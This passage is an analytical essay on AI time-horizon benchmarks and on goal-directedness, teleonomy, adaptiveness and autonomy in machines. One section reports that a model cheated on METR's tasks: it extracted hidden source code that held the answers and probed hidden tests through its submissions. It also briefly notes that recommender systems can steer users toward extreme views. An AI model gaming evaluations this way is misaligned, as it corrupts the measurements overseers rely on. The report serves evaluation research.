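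These results concern software and closely related fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential growth there but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A time horizon measures difficulty and reliability within one family of tasks and gives little information about breadth.

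Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmark badly overstates what AI can do in actual research. Using figures OpenAI and Google released about their internal work, he calculates that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The 80% horizons he extrapolates from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long.

Part of this gap arises because the task lengths are based on different people's working speeds. Naam acknowledges that an expert in a field may work up to ten times as fast as the programmers METR times, so a 16-minute job for an OpenAI researcher might take well over two hours on METR's scale. A full tenfold correction would shrink the gaps to roughly threefold and fourfold. Those are still large, and METR's own finding about messy tasks also suggests a gap. Naam's 16 minutes includes an upward adjustment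 for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. His evidence is good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of task one can safely delegate at work, but it is weaker as an exact measure of the difference.

METR also tested judgement in its November update, with much less impressive results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by *MIT Technology Review*, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article's explanation is that developers have improved coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. This works well when a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply to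 choosing a research direction, where success may take years to confirm. In Rotolo's terms, the gap is widest in practical cognition, which the original time-horizon tasks barely test because they come with a clear criterion of success.

### What counts as success

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but got three incompatible results because the model cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. In another, it put code in its interim submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same type of harness.

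METR normally counts attempts in which a model cheats as failures. Scored that way, GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). When METR counted the cheating attempts as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes. When METR discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). The highest estimate was more than 20 times the lowest, although only the scoring of the cheating attempts differed.

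The 71-hour estimate is a poor compromise because the discarded attempts included all the data on several of the long tasks, which are the most informative ones for a model at this level. Its interval is enormous as a result. The 11.3-hour estimate may understate the model's skill because it counts copied answers as failures, and a model that copied an answer might have been able to solve the problem honestly. Counting those attempts as successes credits the model with a skill that the task was not testing. Finding a hole in a test environment does take skill, but it is no evidence that the model can write the program that the task asked for.

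METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so even the 11.3-hour figure may partly reflect how METR phrased its tasks. It considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. Instead, it used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

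### Skill and working unaided

In METR's runs, the agent has to finish the task without help. A model that needs someone to correct one wrong assumption early in a ten-hour task fails, even if it would complete the rest alone. The score therefore depends both on how well the agent does each part of the work and on the lack of help when it goes wrong.

Suppose a task has ten parts, an agent gets each part right 95% of the time, and any uncorrected error ruins the result. Working alone, the agent succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself ten times). If a supervisor catches and repairs half of the errors, each part comes out right 97.5% of the time, and the success rate rises to about 78% even though the agent's skills are the same.

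METR's comparisons between models still compare skill, because every model works under the same condition. But they give extra weight to the skills that matter most to an agent working alone, such as noticing and recovering from its own mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use. A supervisor can make up for weaknesses in some of these skills. A model that writes excellent code but never checks it might therefore do poorly on METR's tasks and still be the better choice for a programmer who reviews everything. Feng and colleagues' proposed "assisted evaluation" would reveal this difference.

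A long horizon also does not show how independent an agent is in use, since its developers can still make it wait for approval.

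## Serving a goal and representing a goal

Two heating controllers can need equally little supervision and keep a house equally warm, yet differ in cognitive architecture. One might store the temperature the owner wants and work out how to reach it, while the other has reflexes, built in or trained, that produce the same temperature. Both are teleonomic, because they reliably tend towards a result, but only the first is also teleological, because it uses a stored goal to guide its behaviour.

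Omicini describes an artificial system as having a goal in its designer's mind and a function in its own body. A teleonomic machine needs nothing more, because its designer can do all the thinking about the goal in advance. A teleological machine also contains a representation of the goal.

### How the words changed

"Teleology" traditionally meant explaining things by their ends, as in the claim that an acorn sprouts to become an oak. Many scientists distrusted such explanations because they seemed to let a future event cause a present one. In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow gave the word a mechanical meaning. They called behaviour teleological when negative feedback controls it, meaning the system keeps acting to shrink the gap between its present state and a target. A thermostat is teleological in their sense, but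 only teleonomic by the definitions above.

The biologist Colin Pittendrigh proposed the word "teleonomic" in 1958 so that his colleagues could describe end-directed systems without endorsing Aristotle's view of causes. They could say that a turtle comes ashore to lay its eggs without implying that the future egg-laying causes it to come ashore. Ernst Mayr later restricted the word to processes that are goal-directed because of a program, such as the genetic information in an animal's cells. Teleonomy as defined here is broader and requires only that the tendency toward a goal comes from design, selection or training.

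According to Omicini, Castelfranchi described software agents as "teleonomic / teleologic" entities without separating the two terms, meaning that their behaviour is never accidental, even when it is non-deterministic. Castelfranchi and Rosaria Conte drew the distinction under other names in 1995. A *goal-governed* agent explicitly represents its goals, which drive its choice of actions. A *goal-oriented* agent does not represent its goal, because a programmer has designed its behaviour to achieve it. These terms closely match teleology and teleonomy, respectively. When discussing architectures, Omicini calls agents that represent their goals "goal-directed", but other researchers use that term for any behaviour that seems to aim at something, whatever produces it.

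Some writers set a stricter standard for teleology. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (Haidemariam, 2026) uses "synthetic teleology" for an artificial system's ability to generate and regulate its own goals through continual self-evaluation. A navigation program that stores a destination and compares routes would not qualify, because the driver chose the destination. Synthetic teleology is close to what Castelfranchi calls motivational autonomy. The concept is useful, but it combines the question of whether a machine represents a goal with the question of where the goal came from.

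Teleonomy raises a different difficulty, which is how to say what result a machine is for. Haidemariam reviews several theories of function. Causal-role theories define a part's function as what it contributes to the capacities of a larger system. Etiological theories define a trait's function by its history, as whatever selection favoured the trait for. Intentionalist theories define an artefact's function by what its designer intended.

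These theories usually imply the same function for a thermostat but can imply different functions for a trained machine. Suppose engineers who want a warm room train a heating controller by rewarding it whenever a sensor reads 20 degrees, and the sensor hangs directly above the radiator. Both the intentionalist and the etiologist could call the controller teleonomic, but the intentionalist could say its function is to warm the room, as the engineers intended, while the etiologist could say its function is to warm the sensor, because training selected for that.

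### Three ways to heat a room

Suppose a room stays at 14 degrees overnight with the heating off, and the boiler warms it by 2 degrees an hour. The owner wants the room to be 20 degrees at 7:00 without wasting fuel. She could use a thermostat, a learned reflex or a planner.

A thermostat works by negative feedback. In effect, it compares the air temperature with a reference value, the setting on the dial, and runs the boiler until the difference disappears. The room will be warm at 7:00, but only because the thermostat has kept it warm all night.

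Riegler points out in *The paradox of autonomy* that designers concentrate on a machine's output, whereas a feedback system controls its input. A thermostat controls the reading of its own sensor, so if somebody leaves a candle burning underneath it, the boiler stays off while the room freezes. Riegler also describes the psychologist William Powers's theory that organisms achieve more complex goals with a hierarchy of feedback loops, in which each loop supplies the reference value for the one below. For example, a loop that monitored the fuel bill could turn the thermostat down when spending ran high. Feedback can therefore produce fairly elaborate behaviour without prediction.

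The learned reflex is a small neural network that reads the temperature at midnight and produces a starting time for the boiler. Its developer runs thousands of simulated nights, gives it a reward for a room at 20 degrees at 7:00 and deducts points for fuel. After each night, a training program adjusts the numbers in the network to make well-rewarded choices more likely. The developer then freezes the numbers and installs the network. It reads 14 degrees and starts the boiler at 4:00. The reward guided the training, but it is not part of the finished device, and nothing about the procedure requires the network to store "20 degrees at 7:00" anywhere. (It doesn't rule this out either, since some trained networks, including one that plays chess, show signs of having learned to look ahead.)

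The planner stores both the goal and a model of the room, which includes the boiler's rate of 2 degrees an hour. At midnight it predicts the results of several starting times. If the boiler starts at 3:00, the room will reach 20 degrees at 6:00 and need an hour of extra heating. If it starts at 5:00, the room will be only 18 degrees at 7:00. Starting at 4:00 achieves the goal with the least fuel, so the planner chooses that time.

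On an ordinary night, the reflex and the planner start the boiler at the same minute. They behave differently when something changes.

| | Ordinary night | New boiler, 4 degrees an hour | Old boiler, but the owner wants warmth at 5:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat set to 20 | Heats all night | Heats all night in shorter bursts | Room is warm at 5:00, as always |
| Learned reflex | Starts at 4:00 | Starts at 4:00; room is warm by 5:30 | Starts at 4:00; room is 16 degrees at 5:00 |
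| Planner, once informed | Starts at 4:00 | Starts at 5:30 | Starts at 2:00 |

The owner can change the planner's goal by editing one number. She doesn't know how to find such a number in the reflex, so the developer has to retrain it.

One could reasonably say that the thermostat's dial represents a goal, because turning it also changes the result the device produces. But the setting only fixes the temperature at which the switch closes, whereas the planner uses its goal to assess starting times it has not tried and may never try. Nothing in the thermostat uses the setting to choose between courses of action in this way, which is a good reason not to call the device teleological. The boundary is still not sharp, and a programmable thermostat with a few stored rules would be nearer to it.

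### Belief–desire–intention agents

The belief–desire–intention (BDI) agent is a standard software design for agents that represent their goals. It is based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of human planning, which Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned into a framework for software. In Omicini's account, beliefs are the agent's current information about the world, desires are states of the world that it is trying to achieve, and intentions are the means it has chosen, usually plans.

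Imagine a hospital robot that carries samples to a laboratory. It works through a loop:

1. It reads a queue of events. A nurse has asked for a delivery from ward 3, and the lift has broken down.
2. It looks in its plan library for plans that fit the request and its beliefs. The plan "take the lift" applies only when the lift works, which leaves "take the ramp".
3. It chooses among the remaining options, rejects any that conflict with its existing intentions, and adopts the ramp plan as an intention.
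4. It carries out the next action in the plan.
5. It adds new events to the queue, drops the intentions that it has fulfilled or that have become impossible, and starts again.

An intention, unlike a desire, settles what the robot will do. The robot may desire both to deliver the sample and to recharge its battery, and these desires compete until it chooses. Once it intends to deliver the sample, it stops weighing the two, looks for ways to make the delivery, and tries another route if the first one fails. It does not have to intend every side effect it expects. The robot may predict that it will delay a porter on the ramp, but if the porter is elsewhere, it won't try to find and delay him.

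An agent that commits to an intention can go wrong if the world changes while it plans. Somebody may park a bed on the ramp, for example, while the robot is choosing a route. Omicini lists three conditions under which such an agent behaves optimally overall, none of them guaranteed in a hospital corridor: its reasoning takes almost no time, the world stays essentially the same while it reasons, or the intention that was best at the start is still the best when it has finished planning.

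A BDI agent represents its goals explicitly, so it is teleological. Unlike the heating planner, however, such agents typically do no planning from first principles, according to Omicini. A programmer writes all the plans in advance, and the agent selects and combines them as the situation requires. The robot can choose the ramp without predicting what will happen there, because the programmer has already judged that the ramp leads to the laboratory. Representing a goal and predicting the outcomes of actions are therefore separate abilities, even though planners combine them.

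### The intentional stance

One possible test of whether a machine has goals is whether attributing goals to it helps us predict its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. We treat an entity *as if* it were a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and work out what such an agent would do. For example, if we see a neighbour leave the house with an umbrella, we can predict that he will put it up when the rain starts, without knowing anything about his brain.

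The obvious objection is that the stance also works for thermostats. We can correctly predict that a thermostat will turn on the heating by saying that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that it is at 17. But if the stance applies to a thermostat, it seems to apply to nearly everything. Omicini observes that people have always been prone to use it that way, as when they make sacrifices to win the favour of gods.

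One reply is that ascribing beliefs and desires to a machine is justified only when it is useful. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that ascribing mental qualities to a machine is useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure or behaviour, or repair it. We can predict what a thermostat will do just as well from "it closes the switch below 20 degrees" as from a description of its desires, and the first is more helpful to an electrician. A complete description of the heating planner's program, however, might run to thousands of lines, whereas we can predict nearly everything it does from "it wants the room at 20 degrees by 7:00 and knows how fast the boiler works".

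This reply is sensible, but it makes the answer depend on what the observer knows. Someone who has never seen inside a thermostat may find it convenient to talk about its desires. The stance also works equally well on the learned reflex and the planner on an ordinary night, although only the planner is certain to contain a goal. Dennett's method predicts behaviour well but was never meant to describe a machine's parts, so it cannot distinguish teleology from teleonomy.

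Two groups of researchers have developed formal tests based on different ideas from Dennett. One test builds on his idea that agents are systems moved by reasons, and the other on his idea that goals are worth ascribing to a system when they help predict its behavior. The two tests give different results for thermostats.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. A policy is a rule for what the system does in each situation. The paper contrasts a firm that sets its price to maximise profit with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The firm would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost, but the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

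Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it has a 75% chance of ending up where it aimed and a 25% chance of slipping the opposite way. The cheese has a 90% chance of being in the right-hand square and a 10% chance of being in the left-hand square. If the mouse aims right, it gets the cheese by arriving on the right when the cheese is there (0.75 × 0.9) or by slipping to the left when the cheese is there (0.25 × 0.1), which adds up to 70%. If it aims left, its chance is 30%.

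The researchers then change the ice or the cheese and give the mouse a chance to learn about the change, for example through repeated trials.

| Chance of going where it aims | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it aims right | Success if it aims left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that seeks cheese should switch from aiming right to aiming left if the cheese moves to the left, or if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually goes the opposite way from where it aims. If both things happen, it should aim right again. A clockwork mouse that always turns right would do as well as a real one in the first row of the table, but it would not switch to the left in the second or third.

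Kenton and colleagues also use such changes to separate ends from means. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. A mouse that cares only about cheese will stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that it valued its position as a means of getting cheese. It adapts to changes in where the cheese is even if getting the cheese has no further effect, so their method classifies getting the cheese as the goal.

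The definition depends on demanding assumptions. To prove that their procedure identifies every agent correctly, Kenton and colleagues assume that agents always choose the best available policy and never switch between equally good ones without a reason. The tester also has to make a change that alters which policy is best. If the chance of cheese on the right fell from 90% to 60%, the mouse would still do better by aiming right (55% against 45%), so even a perfect cheese-seeker would behave as before.

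A thermostat fails this test. Kenton and colleagues imagine changing a heater so that it cools the room instead. The existing thermostat would keep turning the heater on whenever the room was cold, making the room colder. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* counts as an agent. Similarly, a policy that is frozen after training generally fails the test on its own, although the training process passes. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, which describes well where teleonomy comes from.

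The test can also show whether a system influences people on purpose or as a by-product. Recommendation systems may push users towards extreme views because extreme users click more predictably. To remove this incentive to change opinions, earlier researchers proposed rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for real clicks. Kenton and colleagues reply that whether this works depends on where the model comes from. If engineers build it from past users' data, a change in how people respond to recommendations would change the model, then the predicted clicks and the system's policy. By their criterion, the system would still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

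### Predicting behaviour better than chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, treat the matter as one of degree. They measure how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. A utility function U describes the goal by giving each outcome a number, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is:

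MEG(π, U) = max over m of E_π [ Σ ( ln m(D | observations) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, D is a decision, n is the number of options, and the sum covers all the decisions. E_π is the average over what the system actually does. Each m is a model of how a system with the goal U might behave. There is one model for every level of success, from the worst possible to the best, so a clumsy agent can still count as goal-directed. Each model is otherwise as random as possible, so that it assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. The formula takes the model that best predicts the system's decisions and calculates how far its predictions beat a random guess, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

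Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 90% of the time. The models give each option a probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility), where β sets how reliably the agent chooses the better option. The best model gives the cheese side a probability of 90%, which requires β = ln 3, or about 1.1. Its average log-probability is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.325, about 0.37 nats higher than the −0.693 (ln 0.5) of a random guess.

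| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 nats |
| 90% | 0.37 nats |
| 100% | 0.69 nats |
| 10% | 0.37 nats |

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. If the mouse makes ten trips and goes towards the cheese on nine of them, that record is about 40 times as probable under the model with the goal as under random movement. A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37, because such consistent failure is equally unlikely to happen by chance. The researchers note that one could give this mouse a negative score instead.

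Doubling all the utilities does not change the score, and the score is zero for any outcome that the system cannot affect. Its maximum grows with the number of decisions and options, so a score of 2 nats is impossible in the mouse's single choice but modest in a long game. This makes it risky to compare scores across tasks of different sizes.

When an agent's goal is unknown, one can search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues scored both the official goal and the best-fitting one in a simulated 4-by-10 grid, where an agent has to reach a goal while wind blows it towards a cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to four, which made the task easier. The score for the official goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, with a low of 16.8 at three squares, while the score for the best-fitting goal stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always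 headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal containing only those squares predicted its route better than the official one did.

This result makes sense if the score measures evidence, since success at an easy task is weak evidence of what an agent is trying to do. It also means that a low score can reflect a poor guess about the goal. A high score can be misleading too, because if the class of utility functions is flexible enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions. One can always invent a goal of doing exactly what the policy did. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues consider it uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it produces.

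Unlike Kenton and colleagues' test, MEG cannot distinguish means from ends. Suppose a heating controller affects the tenants' comfort only through the temperature of the room. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the controller must then score at least as high for temperature as for comfort, when the scores are calculated over all possible utility functions for each. The scores would therefore be no evidence that the controller heats the room for the tenants' sake.

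Accidental success is a bigger problem for the measure. A clockwork mouse that always turns left, in a maze where the cheese is always on the left, scores the full 0.69 nats. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers behaviour only in the observed circumstances, and suggest that applying it after deliberate changes to the environment might help. That would bring it closer to Kenton and colleagues' test. MacDermott and colleagues criticise that test because it requires the tester to label some variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as "mechanisms" without a rule for deciding which ones qualify. The same mouse can therefore count as an agent or not depending on how the tester draws the diagram.

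### What the tests leave hidden

Neither test can show whether a machine represents a goal. MEG can't because its formula contains the system's policy but nothing about what produces that policy. On ordinary nights, the learned reflex and the heating planner have the same policy, so they must score the same. A thermostat could score as high as either, because the hypothesis that it keeps the room near 20 degrees predicts its switching almost perfectly.

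Kenton and colleagues' test does separate the reflex from the planner when the owner installs a new boiler, but it detects adaptation, and a machine can adapt without representing a goal. If the developer left the reflex's training program running in the house, it would gradually learn to start the new boiler at 5:30, with no stored goal in the network. A developer could also train the reflex on many different boilers and give it the boiler's power as an input. It would then adjust on the first night. (There may be a limit to this, as Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt have argued that agents which cope with enough such changes must have learned a causal model of their world.)

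A machine can also represent a goal and fail the test. If nobody tells the planner about the new boiler and it has no way to measure the change, it will keep predicting a rise of 2 degrees an hour and start at 4:00. Its goal still guides its choice, but its model of the world is wrong.

MacDermott and colleagues accept that looking inside a system could have advantages over observing its behaviour. If researchers could reverse-engineer the algorithm that a neural network has learned, they might identify its goals in a way that holds up when circumstances change. In 2024 the team described this research as in its infancy and hoped to apply MEG to it by testing utility functions that take a network's internal states as input.

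The decisive experiment for the heating controllers would be to find whatever stores "7:00", change it to "5:00" and see whether the boiler starts two hours earlier. An engineer can do this with the planner in a minute because she knows where the number is. With the trained network, she would first have to find out whether anything in it stores the time.

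## Adapting to a changing environment

A machine that represents its goal can still fail to reach it when the world changes, as the heating planner did when it had no information about the new boiler. An adaptive machine copes with such changes by changing itself. But nearly every machine changes internally as it runs, so anyone who calls a machine adaptive should specify what changes and whether the change helps.

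### State, rule and standard

When somebody presses the button at a pedestrian crossing, the controller counts to 30 seconds and then stops the cars. An engineer can describe it as a state machine, a system whose next state depends on its present state and its input:

next state = f(state, input)

Here the state is the number of seconds on the counter, the input is whether anybody has pressed the button, and f is the rule "count, and switch the lights at 30". While the counter runs, the state changes every second and f stays the same.

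Now suppose the controller also records the traffic and chooses a new waiting time every night. If it replaces 30 seconds with 15, it has changed f, because the same press of the button now has a different result. To choose, it needs a standard, such as keeping the total time that people lose as low as possible. The standard could change too, for instance if each minute that a pedestrian loses came to count as two. With some invented figures for one hour of traffic:

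| Waiting time | Drivers lose | Pedestrians lose | Total | Total if pedestrians count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 60 minutes | 15 minutes | 75 | 90 |
| 30 seconds | 40 minutes | 30 minutes | 70 | 100 |

The controller chooses 30 seconds under the original standard and 15 under the new one, although the traffic is identical.

Adaptiveness concerns changes that a system makes to itself. If a council engineer types in "15", the crossing behaves differently but has not adapted. The controller adapts its rule every night but never its standard. Engineers could add a procedure for revising the standard, such as giving pedestrians more weight when many of them cross on red, but that procedure would then stay as the engineers left it.

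One can also treat the waiting time as part of the state, along with the seconds on the counter. The rule then becomes "count up to the stored number, and each night store the number that delays people the least", and this rule never changes. Whether the crossing changes its rule or only its state therefore depends on which description one uses.

### Levels of abstraction

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, both then at Oxford, built this dependence on description into their account of agents. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, give three criteria. An agent is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing state, autonomous if it can change state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change the "transition rules" by which its state changes. The crossing meets the first criterion when somebody presses the button, the second as its counter ticks,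 and the third when it revises the waiting time. (Autonomy in this sense demands far less than independence from supervision over a whole task, since any ticking clock has it.)

A system meets these criteria only relative to a level of abstraction. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, define this as a finite, non-empty set of observables, which are the features someone has chosen to record. A wine taster records sweetness and acidity, while a buyer records the supplier and the price. Neither is mistaken about the wine, but the buyer's records don't describe its taste.

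Floridi's chapter *Artificial agents and their moral nature* applies the idea to Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes and beads to play noughts and crosses. Menace has about 300 boxes, one for each position it may face, and each box contains coloured beads that stand for the possible moves. The operator picks a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes the move it stands for. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads it played. If it draws, he doubles them, and if it wins, he quadruples them.

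The board's symmetry leaves only a corner, an edge and the centre as different opening moves. If the first box starts with one bead for each, Menace opens in the centre a third of the time. After one win from the centre, four of the six beads in the box are centre beads, so the chance rises to two thirds, and after enough games Menace stops losing.

Whether Menace counts as adaptable depends on what one observes:

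- Somebody who watches a single game sees moves but no learning, so Menace does not appear adaptable.
- Somebody who watches a long series sees the results improve and can infer that its way of choosing moves has changed. Menace appears adaptable.
- Somebody who sees the boxes and the operator's manual finds one fixed procedure for drawing and replacing beads. At this level, Menace is not adaptable.

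Floridi and Sanders consider learning software adaptable for a customer who cannot read its code, but not for someone who can and sees it "simply following rules". Since they require agents to be adaptable, the software is an agent only at the customer's level of description.

They are right that the question needs a stated description, but their verdict on the open boxes is hard to accept, because the manual explains how Menace learns and does not show that it failed to learn. It seems better to treat the beads as Menace's rule, since they do not change while it chooses a move and they determine how it responds to a given position. The manual is then the procedure that revises the rule. Similarly, the crossing's waiting time belongs to its rule because it stays fixed all day while the counter runs. Where to draw the line is still a choice, but anyone can state that choice and check the answer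 that follows from it.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, distinguishes agents by whether the table that controls them is unmodifiable, modifiable or fully modifiable. It says a user might be unable to tell a large unmodifiable table from a modifiable one, since both can produce varied behaviour, but the designer knows which entries can change.

The three criteria have a further gap. Floridi and Sanders themselves say that a swinging pendulum becomes adaptive once its description includes air resistance. The air changes how the pendulum swings, but the pendulum isn't coping with anything. Adaptiveness as defined here therefore requires some measure of coping as well as a change of rule.

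### Ashby's second feedback loop

The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby judged whether a system copes by whether it keeps certain quantities, which he called essential variables, within limits. Barandiaran (2003), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour*, borrows the term for quantities such as an animal's blood glucose level, which the animal can control only by acting on its surroundings. Its metabolism constantly uses up glucose, so the level will eventually move outside the limits if the animal does nothing.

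Ashby's homeostat uses two feedback loops. The same principle could apply to a small robot that recharges under a lamp. In the first loop, the robot's light sensors steer its wheels, and its movement changes what the sensors detect. The essential variable is the battery's charge, which has a lower limit of 20%. The second loop acts only when the charge falls below this limit, changing the connections between sensors and wheels until the charge recovers.

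Suppose somebody swaps the wires to the two wheels. The first loop works as before, so the robot now turns away from the lamp whenever it should turn towards it. When the charge drops to 19%, the second loop starts to try other connections, and eventually it finds one that brings the robot back to the lamp. The robot has changed its rule without any information about the wires, while its standard is still the 20% limit.

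This design can deal with faults that its engineer never considered, but blind search is slow. With three connections and four possible settings for each, there are 64 combinations, which the robot could try in about an hour at one a minute. With ten connections there are more than a million, which would take two years. The second loop also stops searching as soon as the charge is acceptable, so a robot that wobbles to the lamp by an inefficient route will keep doing so.

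Ezequiel Di Paolo used the same principle in 2000 for simulated agents with small neural networks. The essential variables were the firing rates of the artificial neurons, according to *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour* (Di Paolo and Iizuka, 2007). Automated selection favoured agents that performed a task while keeping these rates within limits. Whenever a rate went outside its limits, the connections changed until it was back within them.

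Some of the resulting agents recovered from severe disruptions to their sensors or motors that were new to them. Selection had linked good performance to internal stability, so a disruption that impaired the behaviour also upset the firing rates, and restoring the rates restored the behaviour. Only some of the agents developed this link. Without it, a network might regain stable firing rates while its agent did nothing useful.

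### Two simulated agents

Di Paolo and Iizuka compare two ways of making an agent set its own goals, and offer the first as an example of how not to do it.

The first agent moves left and right while objects fall towards it. It should catch circles and avoid diamonds when an outside signal is 0, and do the reverse when the signal is 1. The best agents the researchers evolved for this task succeeded more than 85% of the time. The researchers then replaced the outside signal with a circuit of two artificial neurons inside the agent. The circuit oscillates while nothing is in view. When an object appears, the circuit settles at a high or low value, depending on where it is in its cycle, and this value becomes the signal. The agent now catches some circles and avoids others, so an observer might call it capricious.

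This agent gives itself instructions in a loose sense, but Di Paolo and Iizuka object that the circuit and the network form one system only because the designer says so. The circuit could sit in another room and operate the agent by remote control. A module has replaced the human controller, but the rest of the agent is as controlled as before.

The remote-control argument is weaker than it looks. A robot's entire controller could also be put in another room and connected by radio, so distance doesn't determine whether the parts belong together. A better objection is that catching or missing an object doesn't change how the circuit chooses next time. The agent switches goals without adapting, because its state changes but the rule that turns states into choices stays the same.

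The second agent is a simulated wheeled robot with sensors for two kinds of light, A and B. Each of its neurons has two ranges of firing rates, one linked to approaching A and the other to approaching B. While the firing rates stay within either set of ranges, the connections do not change. When a rate leaves its range, the connections to that neuron change in a way that tends to bring the rate back. The researchers evolved the robot to approach each kind of light with its firing rates in the matching ranges, and did not favour either light.

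They then showed it both lights together, 100 times in a row, at random positions. Each time, it went to one of them. It approached B for about the first 25 presentations, switched to A for about 35, and then switched again.

To find out what produced these choices, the researchers swapped the lights while the robot was on its way to A. If it was still far off, it turned and followed A to the new position, but if it had nearly arrived, it carried on to B, which now stood in front of it. They also restarted the robot from its internal state at several points in the series, each time with the lights in many different positions. From its state at presentation 20, it went to B almost wherever the lights were, and from presentation 50, it nearly always went to A. From presentations 25 and 95, its choice depended on where the lights stood. The robot therefore alternated between periods of commitment,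 when it ignored the other light, and periods when its surroundings could easily change its choice.

The second robot's preferences emerge from the way its connections, firing rates and movements constrain one another, and no part of it issues goals. Di Paolo and Iizuka conclude that autonomy is a property of how the whole system is organised, not a function that a designer could assign to an extra component. They also reject measuring autonomy by how much of an agent's behaviour has internal causes, since all behaviour has both internal and external causes.

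The comparison illustrates this conclusion but does not prove it. The two agents differ in their tasks, in whether their connections can change, and in whether all their parts evolved together, so one can't attribute the difference in behaviour to organisation alone. The narrower claim that adding a module that picks goals does not make a system adaptive still seems right, because adaptiveness depends on how the results of behaviour change the mechanisms that produce it. This is a good reason to place adaptiveness under architecture rather than on a list of cognitive skills.

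Di Paolo and Iizuka do not claim that the second robot is fully autonomous. They chose its ranges of firing rates arbitrarily, and the ranges never change. They would prefer ranges formed by the robot's own history, which would require the robot to change its standard as well as its rule.

### Living things as the model

Di Paolo and Iizuka set a demanding standard for robots because they base their idea of autonomy on living things. They define an autonomous system as several processes that actively generate and sustain an identity under precarious conditions. Each process must depend on others in the same network and would tend to run down outside it. For example, a cell's membrane holds in the chemicals whose reactions help rebuild the membrane. If the cell breaks open, the reactions and the repairs stop.

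A system can maintain itself to some degree without being autonomous. Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez (2008), in *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models*, point out that a candle flame can recover from a small puff of air, because its temperature rises again and restores the flow of air that feeds it. They do not call the flame autonomous, because it merely reacts. A cell, by contrast, spends energy moving ions across its membrane to prevent an osmotic crisis, in which the wrong balance of water would damage it. The cell controls its exchanges with its surroundings, which helps maintain the organisation that makes this control possible.

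By this standard, learning alone cannot make a machine autonomous. Di Paolo and Iizuka argue that a system that cannot regenerate itself follows the laws of its design, "no matter how plastic, adaptive, or life-like its performance". They do not rule out artificial autonomy, but the designer would have to create conditions in which a system could form itself, rather than specify the finished system.

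Engineers can reply that they are asking a different question. A council that buys a controller for its crossing wants to know whether it will run unattended and cope with new traffic, not whether it can grow its own circuits. A learning controller can run the crossing even though it does not maintain itself, and a bacterium's ability to maintain itself would not enable it to do the same job. Moreno and colleagues also separate the two questions. They say that research on life should not treat producing autonomy as a technological goal, and that artificial models matter because they help people understand living things. Barandiaran notes that roboticists often use "autonomous" for an agent that operates in the real world without an external energy supply, and presents self-maintenance as a deeper sense of the word.

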